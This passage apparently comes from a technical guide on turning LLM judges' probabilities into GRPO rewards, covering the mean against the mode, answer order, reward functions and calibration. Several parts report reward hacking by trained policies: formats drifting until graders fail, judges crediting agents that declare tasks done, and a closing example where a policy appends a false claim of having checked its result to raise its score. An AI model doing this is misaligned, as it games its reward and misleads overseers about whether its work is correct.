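Many evaluation scripts keep only the judge's most likely label, the mode of the distribution, and discard the probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mode with the mean, or expected score, using four judges and two benchmarks of response pairs with known preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored one response at a time from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

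Most of the difference in accuracy between the mean and the mode comes from ties. Suppose a judge assigns 60% probability to a score of 7 for each of two responses, with the other 40% on 8 for one response and on 3 for the other. The mode is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 5.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that, in general, the mode can lose distinctions the mean keeps. With Llama 3.1 8B, the modes were tied on 35% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean was higher for the better response in 69% of those. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

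For a judge with two labels, the mean is $p$ and the mode is the verdict alone, so these results favor keeping the probability. However, they only cover agreement with preferences, and Wang and colleagues did not train any policies.

### Reasoning before the verdict

When a judge reasons in writing before giving a label, the label's probability mostly reflects the argument it has just written. If that argument ends "so the answer is wrong", the next token is nearly certain. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning narrows the judge's score distribution. With scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, GPT-4o's distribution on RewardBench had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

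The narrowing often hurt. When the judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, skipping the reasoning was better in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B got 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without. Small judges needed the reasoning when they had to name the better of two responses directly. In that setting, the same model got 74.2% with it and 68.6% without. Lee and colleagues found a similar effect with pairwise labels for summaries, where reasoning raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.5% under their basic prompt.

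Neither result settles the matter for technical questions, given how well reasoning judges did in the mathematics experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues. A team that wants both the reasoning and a graded score can sample several arguments $z_1,\dots,z_K$ and average the probability that follows each:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{correct} \mid x, y, z_k)$$

This takes $K$ times as much compute and may not help. When Lee and colleagues tried it on their pairwise labels, agreement with people fell.

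### Averaging over the order of the options

A judge that sees only one response can also be sensitive to the order in which the prompt lists the labels. As with pairs, the team can remedy this by using one prompt that lists "correct" first and another that lists "incorrect" first, then averaging the two probabilities. In tests by Agnihotri and Kapoor, next-token readout lost 5.4 points of accuracy on single answers without this averaging, while the trained head lost at most 0.8.

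With a pairwise judge, it is better to average the probabilities from both answer orders before taking a verdict. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The two verdicts cancel out, but the average probability is 0.65, which still favors A. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on RewardBench, with Llama 3.1 8B choosing between "better", "equal" and "worse". Accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the verdicts from the two orders and 73.1% when they averaged the distributions first.

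Averaging doesn't make every prompt usable. In the two-answer test from *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, the judge had to identify which of two mathematics solutions was its own. It gave the smaller model's solution an average probability of 0.77 when that solution came first and 0.11 when it came second. The researchers concluded that this setup gave no stable signal and never trained on it.

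A team that can run the judge in only one order per response should at least use the same order for every response in a GRPO group. A bias that affects all the responses equally then mostly disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Drawing the order at random for each response would turn the bias into noise within the group, which subtracting the mean can't remove.

### Direct RLAIF, an early version

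The variant in which Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model, first described in 2023, already had most of these parts. They call it direct RLAIF, for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The judge receives a response and instructions for rating it from 1 to 10. The training code reads the probability of each of the ten score tokens, normalizes them, computes the expected score $s$, and rescales it to run from −1 to 1. A linear rescaling would be

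$$r = \frac{s - 5.5}{4.5}$$

The judge was the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, the same size as the policy. Human raters preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those of the starting policy 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained on a reward model that had learned from the same judge's pairwise labels. When raters compared the two trained policies directly, they chose direct RLAIF 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the starting policy 66% of the time, even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

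These results are encouraging for a weak judge, which agreed with people only 62.7% of the time when Lee and colleagues used it to label pairs of summaries. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the readout. Unlike the alternative, direct RLAIF asks for scores instead of pairwise choices and also judges the policy's current responses.

### Which function of the probability

The team can use $p$ itself as the reward, or $\log p$, the logit $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, or a verdict that is 1 when $p$ exceeds one half. All four rank responses the same way, except that the verdict creates ties. They differ in how much the reward changes for a given gap in $p$, and we can quantify the effect of this using the standard objective with its KL penalty.

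For a fixed prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Define a target distribution that multiplies the reference model's probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and leaves

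$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use this result in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* to argue that RL with a KL penalty is a form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

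The reading becomes exact for one choice of reward. If $r = \beta\log p$, the target is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p(y)$. By Bayes' rule, that is the distribution of the reference model's responses given that the judge has labeled them "good":

$$P(y \mid \text{good}) = \frac{P(\text{good}\mid y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{P(\text{good})}$$

Korbak and colleagues analyze the case $\beta = 1$, where the reward is $\log p$. With the same reward and a smaller $\beta$, the target is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this amounts to conditioning on ten independent "good" verdicts.

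If two answers have $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.6$, and the reference model is equally likely to write either, the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ prefers the first by a factor of $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. The table shows this factor for these answers and two other pairs.

| Reward | 0.9 against 0.6 | 0.02 against 0.01 | 0.999 against 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta\log p$ | 1.5 | 2 | 1.01 |
| $p$ | 20 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
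| $\log p$ | 58 | 1,024 | 1.1 |
| Logit | 60 million | 1,133 | 11 billion |
| Verdict | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The logarithm magnifies differences near 0, so it mostly steers the policy away from answers that the judge gives a very low probability of being correct. The logit magnifies differences near both 0 and 1. This is risky near 1, because a policy under training will find wrong answers that the judge gives a high probability of being correct, and small increases in $p$ there raise the logit sharply. Software usually clips $p$ to keep $\log p$ and the logit finite.

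Exact Bayesian conditioning may improve accuracy less than the team wants. If these two answers were the only ones, and the probabilities were accurate, the reference model would be right 75% of the time. Conditioning on a single "good" verdict raises that to 78%, while using $p$ as the reward raises it to 89%. Another reason to use $p$ is that the expected reward equals the policy's accuracy when the probabilities are accurate. The average of $\log p$ doesn't measure accuracy, since one confident "incorrect" can outweigh many good answers.

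These factors describe the policy that training would reach at the optimum, but most runs stop well before that. With $\beta = 0$, every increasing function has the same optimum, a policy that writes only the top-scoring answer. The choice of function then affects only how training approaches that optimum, which GRPO also changes.

### What GRPO keeps

In standard GRPO, adding a constant to every reward in a group or multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change the advantages. Pulling scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 halfway toward 0.5, for example, gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which produce the same advantages. The rescaling in direct RLAIF would make no difference either. The factor $\beta$ in $\beta\log p$ also cancels, so exact Bayesian conditioning and the much more aggressive $\log p$ give the same advantages.

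The same property enlarges tiny differences. Scores of 0.981, 0.980, 0.980 and 0.979 have a standard deviation of about 0.0007, and their advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 give the same advantages. *ViRA* (2026) calculates that if 12 responses are all correct and one has a lower reward than the rest, that response's advantage is −3.32, however small the difference. A wrong answer in a group that is half right gets only −1.

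Only the order of the responses and their relative spacing survive. With two responses per group, only the order is left, because the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards tie. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes this for the general case. For the pair at 0.9 and 0.6, the factors of 20, 58 and 60 million in the table therefore all produce the same update.

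With larger groups, the choice of function still has some effect. The next table shows the advantages for four responses to one prompt.

| Reward | $p=0.95$ | $p=0.90$ | $p=0.60$ | $p=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0.91 | 0.77 | −0.07 | −1.61 |
| $\log p$ | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −1.71 |
| Logit | 1.01 | 0.68 | −0.11 | −1.58 |
| Verdict | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

The logarithm makes the doubtful answer at 0.60 more likely because it mainly contrasts that answer with the one at 0.05. The other two graded rewards make the doubtful answer slightly less likely. These differences are modest compared with those in the earlier table.

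Removing the division can help when the differences it enlarges are mostly noise. In experiments with a reward model, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved the quality and variety of the responses.

Repeated sampling also adds noise. If four responses all have a true probability of 0.95 and each gets ten sampled verdicts, the counts will differ by chance in 86% of such groups, and standard GRPO will update the policy at full strength on that chance difference. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trained recommender models on averaged votes, shows that dividing by the group's standard deviation can give one vote out of 40 the same weight as a unanimous result. One of its runs diverged, but another trained normally, and the paper treats the problem as a worst case.

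### When calibration can matter at all

The team can calibrate the judge's probabilities by fitting a correction to labels. Whether this changes the trained policy depends on the reward function and the version of GRPO.

With standard GRPO and the logit as the reward, the most common calibration correction has no effect, because it multiplies the logit by one constant and adds another, and GRPO's normalization removes both. With $p$ or $\log p$ as the reward, the same correction changes the spacing within a group but not the order, so it has no effect in groups of two and usually a small one in larger groups. A judge that is overconfident in the same way about every answer can therefore still provide a good reward. A correction can change the order only if it treats some kinds of answers differently, for example by lowering the scores of long answers more than those of short ones.

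If rewards are not divided by the group's standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, larger score differences produce larger updates. A group with scores from 0.1 to 0.9 then moves the policy 400 times as much as one with scores from 0.979 to 0.981. If the probabilities are accurate, the policy learns most from the questions where choosing well makes the most difference. But a judge that is overconfident on one topic gives that topic too much weight. Agnihotri and Kapoor drop the division so that the calibrated reward keeps its scale.

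The division also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$, so the penalty is weakest when the judge scores the answers almost identically. In the group with a standard deviation of 0.0007, it has less than a thousandth of its nominal strength.

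Under either version, accurate probabilities matter if the score is also used to reject answers below 0.5 or is averaged with the result of a program's check. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) covers a special case of such mixing, where a judge that gives nearly the same score to every response contributes almost nothing to the ranking within the group.

GRPO can also train the judge itself to state probabilities, and dividing by the standard deviation does clearer damage there. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained forecasting agents with rewards for accurate probabilities. The division made their forecasts too extreme, while their top choice was right about as often. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) left the division out when training its judge. In 78% of groups, all the sampled verdicts favored the same side, so the division would only have enlarged small differences in calibration.

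### A reward for being mistaken for the teacher

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (October 2026) compares all four functions in training runs. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, receives a task and one response, and outputs 1 if it judges the response to be its own and 0 otherwise. The renormalized probability of 1, which the study calls $p_{\mathrm{ind}}$ for indistinguishability, measures how well the response passes for the judge's own work, not the probability that it is correct. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, is not given the judge's answers or an answer key.

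The researchers chose the function in a pilot on school mathematics (GSM8K) and Python programming (KodCode). Each run used standard GRPO with groups of four for 374 updates. The table shows the accuracy gain in percentage points on about 300 validation problems per subject.

| Reward | GSM8K | KodCode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p_{\mathrm{ind}}$ | 21.0 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Logit | 15.0 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
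| $p_{\mathrm{ind}}$ | 17.7 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Verdict | 11.7 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The logarithm did best on both subjects, so it was a reasonable choice for the main runs, but this is weak evidence for a general rule. Each figure comes from one run, and the means have standard errors of about 2 points before counting variation between runs. The probability scored higher than the logit on mathematics and lower on programming. The verdict came last, which is consistent with the case for keeping the probabilities, but it scored less than 2 points below $p_{\mathrm{ind}}$.

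The main runs added two subjects, commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) and database queries (Spider), and used 1,000 training questions per subject. The researchers repeated every run three times and compared four kinds of training. One used a more conventional judge reward, for which they asked the same model whether the response was correct and took the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the response being correct. The table gives average accuracy on held-out questions.

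| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | KodCode | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 57.9 | 55.7 | 38.8 | 47.9 |
| $\log p_{\mathrm{ind}}$ | 70.3 | 68.8 | 44.3 | 59.8 |
| $\log P(\text{correct})$ | 71.7 | 68.9 | 45.7 | 40.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the judge's answers | 71.3 | 68.6 | 41.6 | 61.6 |
| Answer key or tests | 69.0 | 71.9 | 47.0 | 59.0 |

Training on $\log p_{\mathrm{ind}}$ raised accuracy by 12.4, 13.0, 5.4 and 11.9 points, and all twelve runs improved. The study has no random-reward run, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the judge's scores. The scores did carry information about correctness. A small edit that made a right answer wrong lowered $\log p_{\mathrm{ind}}$ by 1.2 to 4.3 on average, depending on the subject, while adding a harmless heading changed it by 0.6 to 0.8. Some of the edits that made answers wrong left a final answer that contradicted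 the working above it, which may have made the errors easy to spot.

The low Spider average for $\log P(\text{correct})$ comes from one run that scored 0%. During training, that policy began surrounding its queries with explanatory prose, which the grading program did not accept. By the end, 1,030 of its 1,034 test responses had this format. The average reward fell as the format spread, so the judge's scores did not encourage it, but the penalty was too small to stop it. The other two runs averaged 60.9%, against 62.1% for $\log p_{\mathrm{ind}}$ with the same random seeds. Without the failed run, the two rewards were within 1.5 points of each other on every subject, so the indirect question had no clear advantage over directly asking whether the answer was correct.

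$p_{\mathrm{ind}}$ was a poor estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. It differed from the actual share of correct answers by 44 percentage points on CommonsenseQA and 37 on GSM8K, the two subjects with the largest gains. Large gains despite this error are expected under the standard GRPO formula, because a score that is far too low for every answer can still rank the better ones higher. On questions where the policy gave both right and wrong answers, the right ones had the higher average reward 71% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 83% on GSM8K.

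The researchers also tried a judge that reveals no token probabilities, GPT-5 Mini. They asked it for ten verdicts on each response, and if $m$ of them claimed the response, the reward was

$$r = \log\frac{m+1}{12}$$

The added constants keep the logarithm finite when $m$ is zero. A full run used 80,000 verdicts. In one run per subject, accuracy rose by 13.3 points on CommonsenseQA, 6.9 on KodCode and 15.6 on Spider, so ten coarse votes can be enough to train on.

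On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 22.7 points, to 33.1%. GPT-5 Mini had claimed 85% of the policy's answers from the start, so the reward had little room to separate good answers from bad ones. The policy also gradually began writing its final answers in mathematical typesetting code, which the grading program could not read, so the drop doesn't show that the policy got worse at arithmetic. The researchers suggest adding a light format check to the reward, and a program can run one for any task with a required format.

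## Calibrating the judge's probabilities

Training can succeed even when the scores are far from accurate probabilities, as it did in the runs on $p_{\mathrm{ind}}$. Accuracy matters when training depends on the size of a score as well as its rank. Before correcting the scores, the team has to decide which event they should give the probability of.

### Doubt and disagreement

A judge's score of 0.6 for an answer could mean a 60% chance that the answer is correct. Someone who ran the code or looked up the figure could then replace the 0.6 with 0 or 1. The score could instead mean that 60% of people would call the answer good, and checking the answer would not resolve their disagreement. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the latter meaning, and its target for a pair of responses is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the second response.

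A calibration test with one label per answer can't distinguish the judge's uncertainty about an answer from disagreement among raters. If a judge scores 100 answers at 0.6, everyone might approve of 60 of them and nobody of the other 40, or 60% of people might approve of each answer. With one rater per answer, both cases would produce about 60 approvals, so the scores would look calibrated either way. Distinguishing the two cases requires several labels on the same answer.

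The two targets also lead to different policies. Rewarding the probability that an answer is correct pushes the policy toward answers that are more likely to be true, while rewarding the share of people who approve pushes it toward what the majority prefers. Suppose 60% of users approve only of short answers, 40% approve only of long ones, and the starting policy writes each kind half the time. With the share as the reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy writes short answers 88% of the time, and with no KL penalty it always does. A reward of $\beta\log p$ would instead give a 60–40 split. On factual questions, if most raters share a misconception, a judge that matches their labels perfectly will reward it.

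The team in the running example wants the judge's probability to be the chance that an answer is correct, but its 3,000 pairs record only which of two answers the staff preferred, and both may be wrong. The pairs are good for testing how well a judge ranks answers. To calibrate the judge, the staff will have to label single answers as correct or incorrect, preferably answers from the policy.

### Three measures of error

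Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scores into bins, usually ten of equal width, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ the share that are right, $\mathrm{conf}$ the average score, and $n$ the total number of answers. The Brier score and log loss need no bins. With $y_i = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they are

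$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. They differ mostly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If the judge gives a wrong answer a 0.999 probability of being correct, that adds almost 1 to the Brier sum but 6.9 to the log loss.

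Suppose a judge gives 100 answers a score of 0.9, and 70 of them are right. It gives another 100 answers a score of 0.3, and 30 of them are right. The first bin is off by 0.2 and the second is exact, so the ECE is 0.10. The Brier score is 0.25 in the first bin and 0.21 in the second, or 0.23 overall. The table compares this judge with a corrected version and with a rule that gives every answer 0.5.

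| Scores | ECE | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as it is | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.688 |
| Judge with 0.9 lowered to 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

The constant has perfect calibration because half of the answers are right, but it is useless as a reward because every answer in a GRPO group would get the same reward. So ECE alone isn't enough to choose a reward. The Brier score works better because it can be split into the variance of the labels (0.25 here), minus the spread in accuracy between the bins (0.04), plus the squared calibration error (0.02). The constant has no calibration error, but it also has no spread to lower its Brier score, because it doesn't separate good answers from bad ones.

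The same problem occurs with real data. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares judges' scores with workers' ratings, corrected the judges' probabilities that workers would accept an output. This cut the error in the overall acceptance share to at most 0.1 percentage points, but a fitted constant that ignored the judges did about as well. When the paper instead calibrated the average rating and then applied a threshold, the acceptance share was off by a median of 10.7 points. Calibrating the exact quantity that the reward will use is safest.

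ECE also depends on the choice of bins and is too high in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated judge spreads its scores evenly from 0 to 1, its measured ECE will still be about 0.10 by chance with 100 labels, and about 0.03 with 1,000.

Published figures also often measure confidence in the verdict rather than the probability of "correct", which can hide a judge's leniency. Suppose half the answers get 0.8 and 70% of them are correct, while the other half get 0.2 and 10% are correct. The judge is 80% confident in every verdict and 80% of its verdicts are right, so its calibration error on verdicts is zero. Yet its probability of "correct" is 10 points too high for every answer.

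### Judges are usually overconfident

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han et al., 2025) measured the confidence of 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 response pairs in which one response is correct and the other is subtly wrong. When the models stated their confidence, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12 percentage points for Qwen3-235B, which chose correctly 77% of the time, to 74 points for Mistral-Nemo, which chose correctly 20% of the time. Other ways of measuring confidence didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o's ECE was 39 points with stated confidence, 45 with token probabilities, and 47 with the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed.

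I would not read the largest of these numbers literally.

Six of the 14 models scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Under JudgeBench's usual protocol, models judge each pair in both orders, so if inconsistent verdicts counted as errors, part of the gap comes from sensitivity to order. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer judges still tend to be too generous. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 27 models judge whether agents operating a computer had completed their tasks in 1,019 runs labeled by people. The judges marked failed runs as successful far more often than they marked successful runs as failed, especially when the agent had declared the task done. On the hardest 284 runs, the average judge was right 52% of the time and the best was right less than 70% of the time. The study tested verdicts, not probabilities, but it suggests that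 most corrections will have to lower the scores.

Reward models are no better calibrated. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the sigmoid function to a public reward model's scores, treated the results as probabilities, and got 0.90 where 47% of the answers were right. This is unsurprising because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary.

### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is a Platt fit, a logistic regression on the logit, or log-odds, of the judge's probability:

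$$p_{\mathrm{cal}} = \sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p) + b\big)$$

The team chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize log loss on labeled answers. A slope $a$ below 1 pulls extreme scores toward the middle, and a negative $b$ lowers every score. With the invented values $a = 0.7$ and $b = -0.8$, a score of 0.9 (a logit of 2.20) becomes a logit of 0.74, or a probability of about 0.68. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.31, and an answer is more likely right than wrong only if its raw score is above 0.76. These values are close to the $a = 0.718$ and $b = -0.799$ that Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted for next-token probabilities on 1,024 labeled answers to mathematics problems.

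Fitting two parameters doesn't take many labels. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), a logistic regression fitted to a small number of human labels beat the raw judges on log loss, calibration error and accuracy across the paper's datasets. But even if the slope were known, 100 labels would leave a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points on a corrected score near 0.5.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, uses a three-parameter version, beta calibration, which can correct scores near 0 and near 1 by different amounts:

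$$p_{\mathrm{cal}} = \sigma\big(a\log p + b\log(1-p) + c\big)$$

Setting $b = -a$ gives back the Platt fit. The paper applies this to panels of judges and finds that keeping the weak ones usually helps. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once the fit reverses its votes. On RewardBench 2, a panel of 174 reward models had a log loss of 0.006 after calibration, against 0.013 for the five most accurate. Losses that small mean the panels were almost always right, so the result may not carry over to harder questions. Running such a panel on every training sample would also be too expensive for most teams.

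Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve shape and requires only that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected one. It sorts the answers by score and averages neighboring groups whose accuracies are out of order. For example, a judge might give equal numbers of answers scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the share of right answers in those groups might be 10%, 50%, 30% and 90%. The middle two groups are then merged, and the corrected scores are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The average corrected score always matches the share of right answers in the labeled data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) relies on this property to estimate average quality.

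However, the merging in isotonic regression is awkward for training because it creates ties, which are common when there are few labels because the curve's steps are wide. Isotonic regression can also narrow the range of scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted isotonic curves to about 300 expert-panel scores. Its judges had been too strict, and raising their scores narrowed the range because the maximum was 5. The smooth Platt curve is the better default for a reward, unless a plot of accuracy against score shows that the Platt curve's shape is clearly wrong.

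### Probes and fine-tuning

A Platt fit doesn't change the order of the answers, but methods that use the judge's internal activations can. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on 4,000 labeled examples by minimizing the Brier score. A probe estimates the chance that the judge's verdict is right from a weighted sum of the judge's activations at its last token. This takes one pass through the judge, compared with about ten for repeated sampling.

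The table gives the range of ECE across six judges. The probes' training data included examples from the first benchmark but none from the other two.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Ten sampled verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.074–0.213 | 0.130–0.260 | 0.018–0.075 |
| JudgeBench | 0.107–0.263 | 0.124–0.276 | 0.048–0.135 |
| RewardBench | 0.007–0.078 | 0.033–0.251 | 0.067–0.190 |

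The probes did worse than stated confidence on RewardBench because the benchmark is easy. Judges that always state high confidence look well calibrated when they are nearly always right, while the probes gave lower confidence estimates because they were trained on harder questions.

Better calibration didn't improve ranking much. On JudgeBench, the probe for Llama 70B cut ECE from 0.145 to 0.077, but with either method, a right verdict got higher confidence than a wrong one 58% of the time. Better calibration without better ranking may help standard GRPO very little. The probe also needs access to the judge's internals and may need refitting whenever the judge changes.

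Fine-tuning the judge takes the most labels but can improve ranking and calibration together. Li and colleagues had GRPO train judges to state a probability $p$, with the reward $1 - (p-y)^2$, where $y$ is a single yes-or-no label. If a share $p^*$ of people would say yes, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-y)^2\big] = (p-p^*)^2 + p^*(1-p^*)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, so the judge does best by reporting the true share, even though it never sees more than one label per pair. This lets developers spread their labels over more prompts. Using Gemma-2-9B and a budget of 50,000 labels, Li and colleagues compared this method (50,000 prompts with one label each) with supervised fine-tuning (5,000 prompts with ten labels each).

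| Method | Squared error against the share | ECE | Brier | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 80.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.122 | 80.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.126 | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.095 | 87.1% |

Temperature scaling is a Platt fit with $b = 0$. It had the lowest ECE in the table but a clearly worse Brier score than reinforcement learning, so anyone choosing by ECE would have picked the weaker judge. It beat supervised fine-tuning on three of the four measures without changing the model. On Qwen-2.5-7B, reinforcement learning was best on all four.

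This experiment used samples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with random personas, in place of real people. The researchers also tested the judges on human labels from another dataset, where the Gemma judge agreed with the majority of three annotators 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That test only checked the judges' verdicts, so it is still unknown whether their stated probabilities match how real people's opinions split.

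| Method | Access needed | Labels used in these studies | Can it reorder answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt fit | Scores | 100 to about 1,000 | No |
| Isotonic regression | Scores | About 300 | No, but it creates ties |
| Linear probe | Internal numbers | 4,000 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 50,000 | Yes |

For the team in the example, a few hundred labeled answers and a Platt fit are the realistic choice.

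### Calibration belongs to a judge and a set of answers

A judge is only ever calibrated on some distribution of answers. The simplest way to break its calibration is to change the base rate, the share of answers that are right. Suppose the judge was calibrated where half of the answers were right, and the team now uses it on harder questions, where 17% are. Suppose also that right answers still get the same spread of scores as before, and so do wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds for each answer change by the ratio of the old and new base-rate odds:

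$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{q'/(1-q')}{q/(1-q)}$$

where $q$ and $q'$ are the old and new base rates. A score of 0.8 has odds of 4. The base-rate odds fall from 1 to 0.205, so the new odds are 0.82 and the score should be about 0.45. In terms of the Platt fit, only $b$ changes, by $-1.59$.

If the assumption holds, the team can estimate the new base rate without labels. Suppose right answers averaged 0.7 and wrong ones 0.3 in the calibration data. A base rate of 17% would then give an average score of 0.368, so the team could infer the base rate from that average. Without correction, the average score would be more than twice the true share of right answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw a smaller gap on problems their policy mostly failed, where the calibrated reward averaged 0.28 and 17% of the answers were right.

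A real change of subject rarely alters only the base rate. When Agnihotri and Kapoor took the correction they had fitted to next-token probabilities on mathematics and applied it to four other domains, ECE rose in every one, from 0.20 to 0.30 on instruction following. Their trained head transferred better, but code was a problem for it too. Of the answers it originally scored above 0.9, 87% were right in mathematics and 74% in code, even though a larger share of all the code answers was right (60% against 36%). A change in the base rate alone would have raised the figure. Their explanation is that a model reading code without running it can't see the edge cases that fail a hidden test. Refitting on 100 code labels lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) describes fitting one correction jointly across different tasks as an open problem, so a team with several kinds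 of question should expect to label some of each.

### Calibration within subgroups

Errors can also cancel out within one dataset. Suppose long answers scored 0.8 are right 65% of the time, short answers scored 0.8 are right 95% of the time, and there are equally many of each. The score of 0.8 is then calibrated overall, but if a GRPO group contains one of each, both get the same reward. Multicalibration requires calibration within many subsets of the data at once, and unlike a single Platt curve, it can change how the answers are ranked.

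*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) calibrates pairwise judges with a tree-based model. The model takes the judge's score and an embedding of the difference between the two responses, and searches for regions where the judge is systematically wrong. The researchers tested groups defined by position, relative length and model family on five preference datasets. The method had a lower worst-group error than Platt and temperature scaling in all 14 combinations tested. On the largest dataset, with 73,900 pairs, the error for length groups fell from 22.5% to 5.6%, and to 2.8% when the model was also given which response was longer as an input. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 63% to 69%, compared with 64% for Platt scaling.

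On the smallest dataset, with 709 pairs, the length error only fell from 16.2% to 13.5%. The guarantees are weaker for rare groups, and the method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data. It also hasn't been extended to judges that score one answer at a time. A flexible model fitted to embeddings and tens of thousands of preferences is close to being a learned reward model again, with the same need for data and the same risk of learning shortcuts.

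A team with a few hundred labels can take the cheap part of the idea and add one or two named features to the Platt fit:

$$p_{\mathrm{cal}} = \sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p) + b + c\,\ell\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the answer in standard deviations from the mean. *Causal Judge Evaluation* includes length in its correction in a similar way and reports more accurate rankings. If $c$ comes out clearly negative, the judge has been overrating long answers.

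### What optimization does to a score

Training causes a shift that is harder to repair, because the policy changes in response to the scores. Suppose 100 answers score 0.8 before training, and 80 of them are right. The policy then learns to end doubtful answers with a line claiming to have checked the result, which raises their scores from 0.3 to 0.8. If 100 of these answers are added to the original 100, and 10 of the added answers are right, only 90 of the 200 answers scoring 0.8 are right, or 45%.

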